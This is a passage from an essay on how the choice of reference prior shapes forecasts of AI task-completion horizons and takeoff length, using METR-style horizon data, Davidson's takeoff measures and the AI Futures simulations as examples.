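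| Horizon longer than | 228 tasks, mostly under 16 hours | About 380 tasks, up to a year of work |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 19% | 43% |
| A month of work (167 hours) | 7% | 27% |
| A year of work (2,000 hours) | 2% | 12% |

A horizon of more than a month is four times as probable under the prior for the larger suite, even though someone learns nothing about AI systems by writing harder tests. This is the same problem as with the radiocarbon curve.

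This does no harm for a system in the middle of the range, which passes some tasks and fails others, because 228 results outweigh the prior. It matters for systems near the top, such as one that solves all 228 tasks. For long horizons, the expected number of failures is the total length of the tasks, about 619 hours in this illustration, divided by the horizon H. A perfect score is then a record with no events, like the 70 years without AGI. Jeffreys's prior on the expected number of failures is proportional to that number to the power −1/2, as it was for a planned count. It gives a posterior median horizon of about 2,700 hours, or 16 months of work. A flat prior on the expected number of failures gives about 900 hours, or five months, and a flat prior on the logarithm of the horizon gives no proper posterior.

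Both medians are many times the length of the longest task, so they depend on the same curve holding for tasks nobody has tried. Kokotajlo wrote in the December 2025 post that METR's method becomes exponentially more expensive as tasks get longer, and worried that METR would have more or less stopped measuring horizons by 2027. If that happens, a default prior would have the most influence just when forecasters most want to know whether progress is speeding up.

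In practice the steepness of the curve is also unknown. Kokotajlo points out that when it is fitted, a system can do better on some group of tasks and get a shorter estimated horizon. In a reference prior analysis, the steepness would be a nuisance parameter, which would change the prior on the horizon. The analyst would also have to choose between the horizon at a 50% success rate and the horizon at 80%, since the two are different functions of the same unknowns.

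### Which quantity is of interest?

A takeoff model produces many outputs, and a reference prior requires the forecaster to choose one. "The length of the takeoff" is not specific enough. In his *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson calls the start and end points of such measures "pretty arbitrary". He mostly uses the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, weighting tasks by what people earned from them in 2020. His simulations give other measures too, all in years:

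| Measure of takeoff length | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 100% of the economy's cognitive tasks | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| 20% to 100% of research and development tasks | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.6 |
| Powerful AI short of AGI to AGI | 0.4 | 2.4 | 10.9 |
| Doubled to tenfold cognitive output | 0.7 | 2.1 | 8.6 |
| 5% to 20% yearly growth in world output | 0.7 | 2.4 | 12.2 |

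If r were the only unknown, the choice wouldn't matter, because each length would be a one-to-one function of r and the reference prior would express the same beliefs. It matters as soon as there is a second unknown. Take a takeoff of ten software doublings, in which the first takes T₀ years and each later one takes b times as long as the one before. The length is

T = T₀ × (1 + b + b² + … + b⁹)

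Suppose that researchers can estimate T₀ to within a factor of two, and that their estimate of 1/r is 1 with a standard error of 0.5. Treat both errors as normal, the first on a logarithmic scale. If r is the quantity of interest, the reference prior is flat on 1/r and on the logarithm of T₀. The chance that r is above 1 is then 49%. (It is not exactly 50% because 1/r can't be negative.)

If the quantity of interest is the takeoff length T, r becomes a nuisance parameter, and its prior depends on how well the data determine r when T is held fixed. Any change in r then requires an offsetting change in T₀, which the data on T₀ can help detect. The offsetting change is larger for slow takeoffs, because their later doublings take up most of the time. With T₀ unchanged, an increase of 0.1 in 1/r lengthens the takeoff by about 7% if r is very large, 37% if r is 1 and 74% if r is one half. The reference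 prior therefore gives more weight to low values of r, and the chance that r is above 1 drops from 49% to about a third, even though the measurements and the model are the same.

Choosing a milestone date, such as the arrival of superintelligence, as the parameter of interest changes the prior again. The date is the start of the takeoff plus its length. Suppose that the start date has a standard error of one year, and that researchers estimate the length at two years, to within a factor of two. If the length is of interest, the prior is flat on its logarithm, and there is a 16% chance that the takeoff lasts more than four years. If the date is of interest, the length becomes the nuisance parameter. The prior is still nearly flat on the logarithm for very short takeoffs, but for long ones it is nearly flat on the number of years. This gives long takeoffs more weight and raises the chance of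 more than four years to 33%.

So a forecaster would get one takeoff length from the prior for the length and another from the prior for the date. She could report both, as Bernardo would suggest, but a simulation calculates the length and the date from the same draws, so it needs a single joint distribution for its inputs.

The AI Futures forecasters build a connection between arrival date and takeoff speed into the joint distribution by assuming that the inputs for coding ability and research taste tend to be high together. In 17% of their December simulations, each doubling takes less than 0.7 times as long as the last. The share is 35% among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. Kokotajlo isn't sure that early arrival and fast takeoff go together. He suggests takeoff might be extremely fast if it comes late, because so much compute will have accumulated by then.

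They also adjust the outputs directly. The model gave a 43% chance that superintelligence follows full automation of coding within three years. Lifland raised this to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy. In the 2026 update, Halstead capped each simulated takeoff at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, with equal probability. This alone guarantees at least a 25% chance of a takeoff of two years or less, and at least a 50% chance of five years or less. Each simulation also had a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, to allow for research steps that no one can speed up. These numbers are plainly his opinions about takeoff length, and readers who disagree can replace them.
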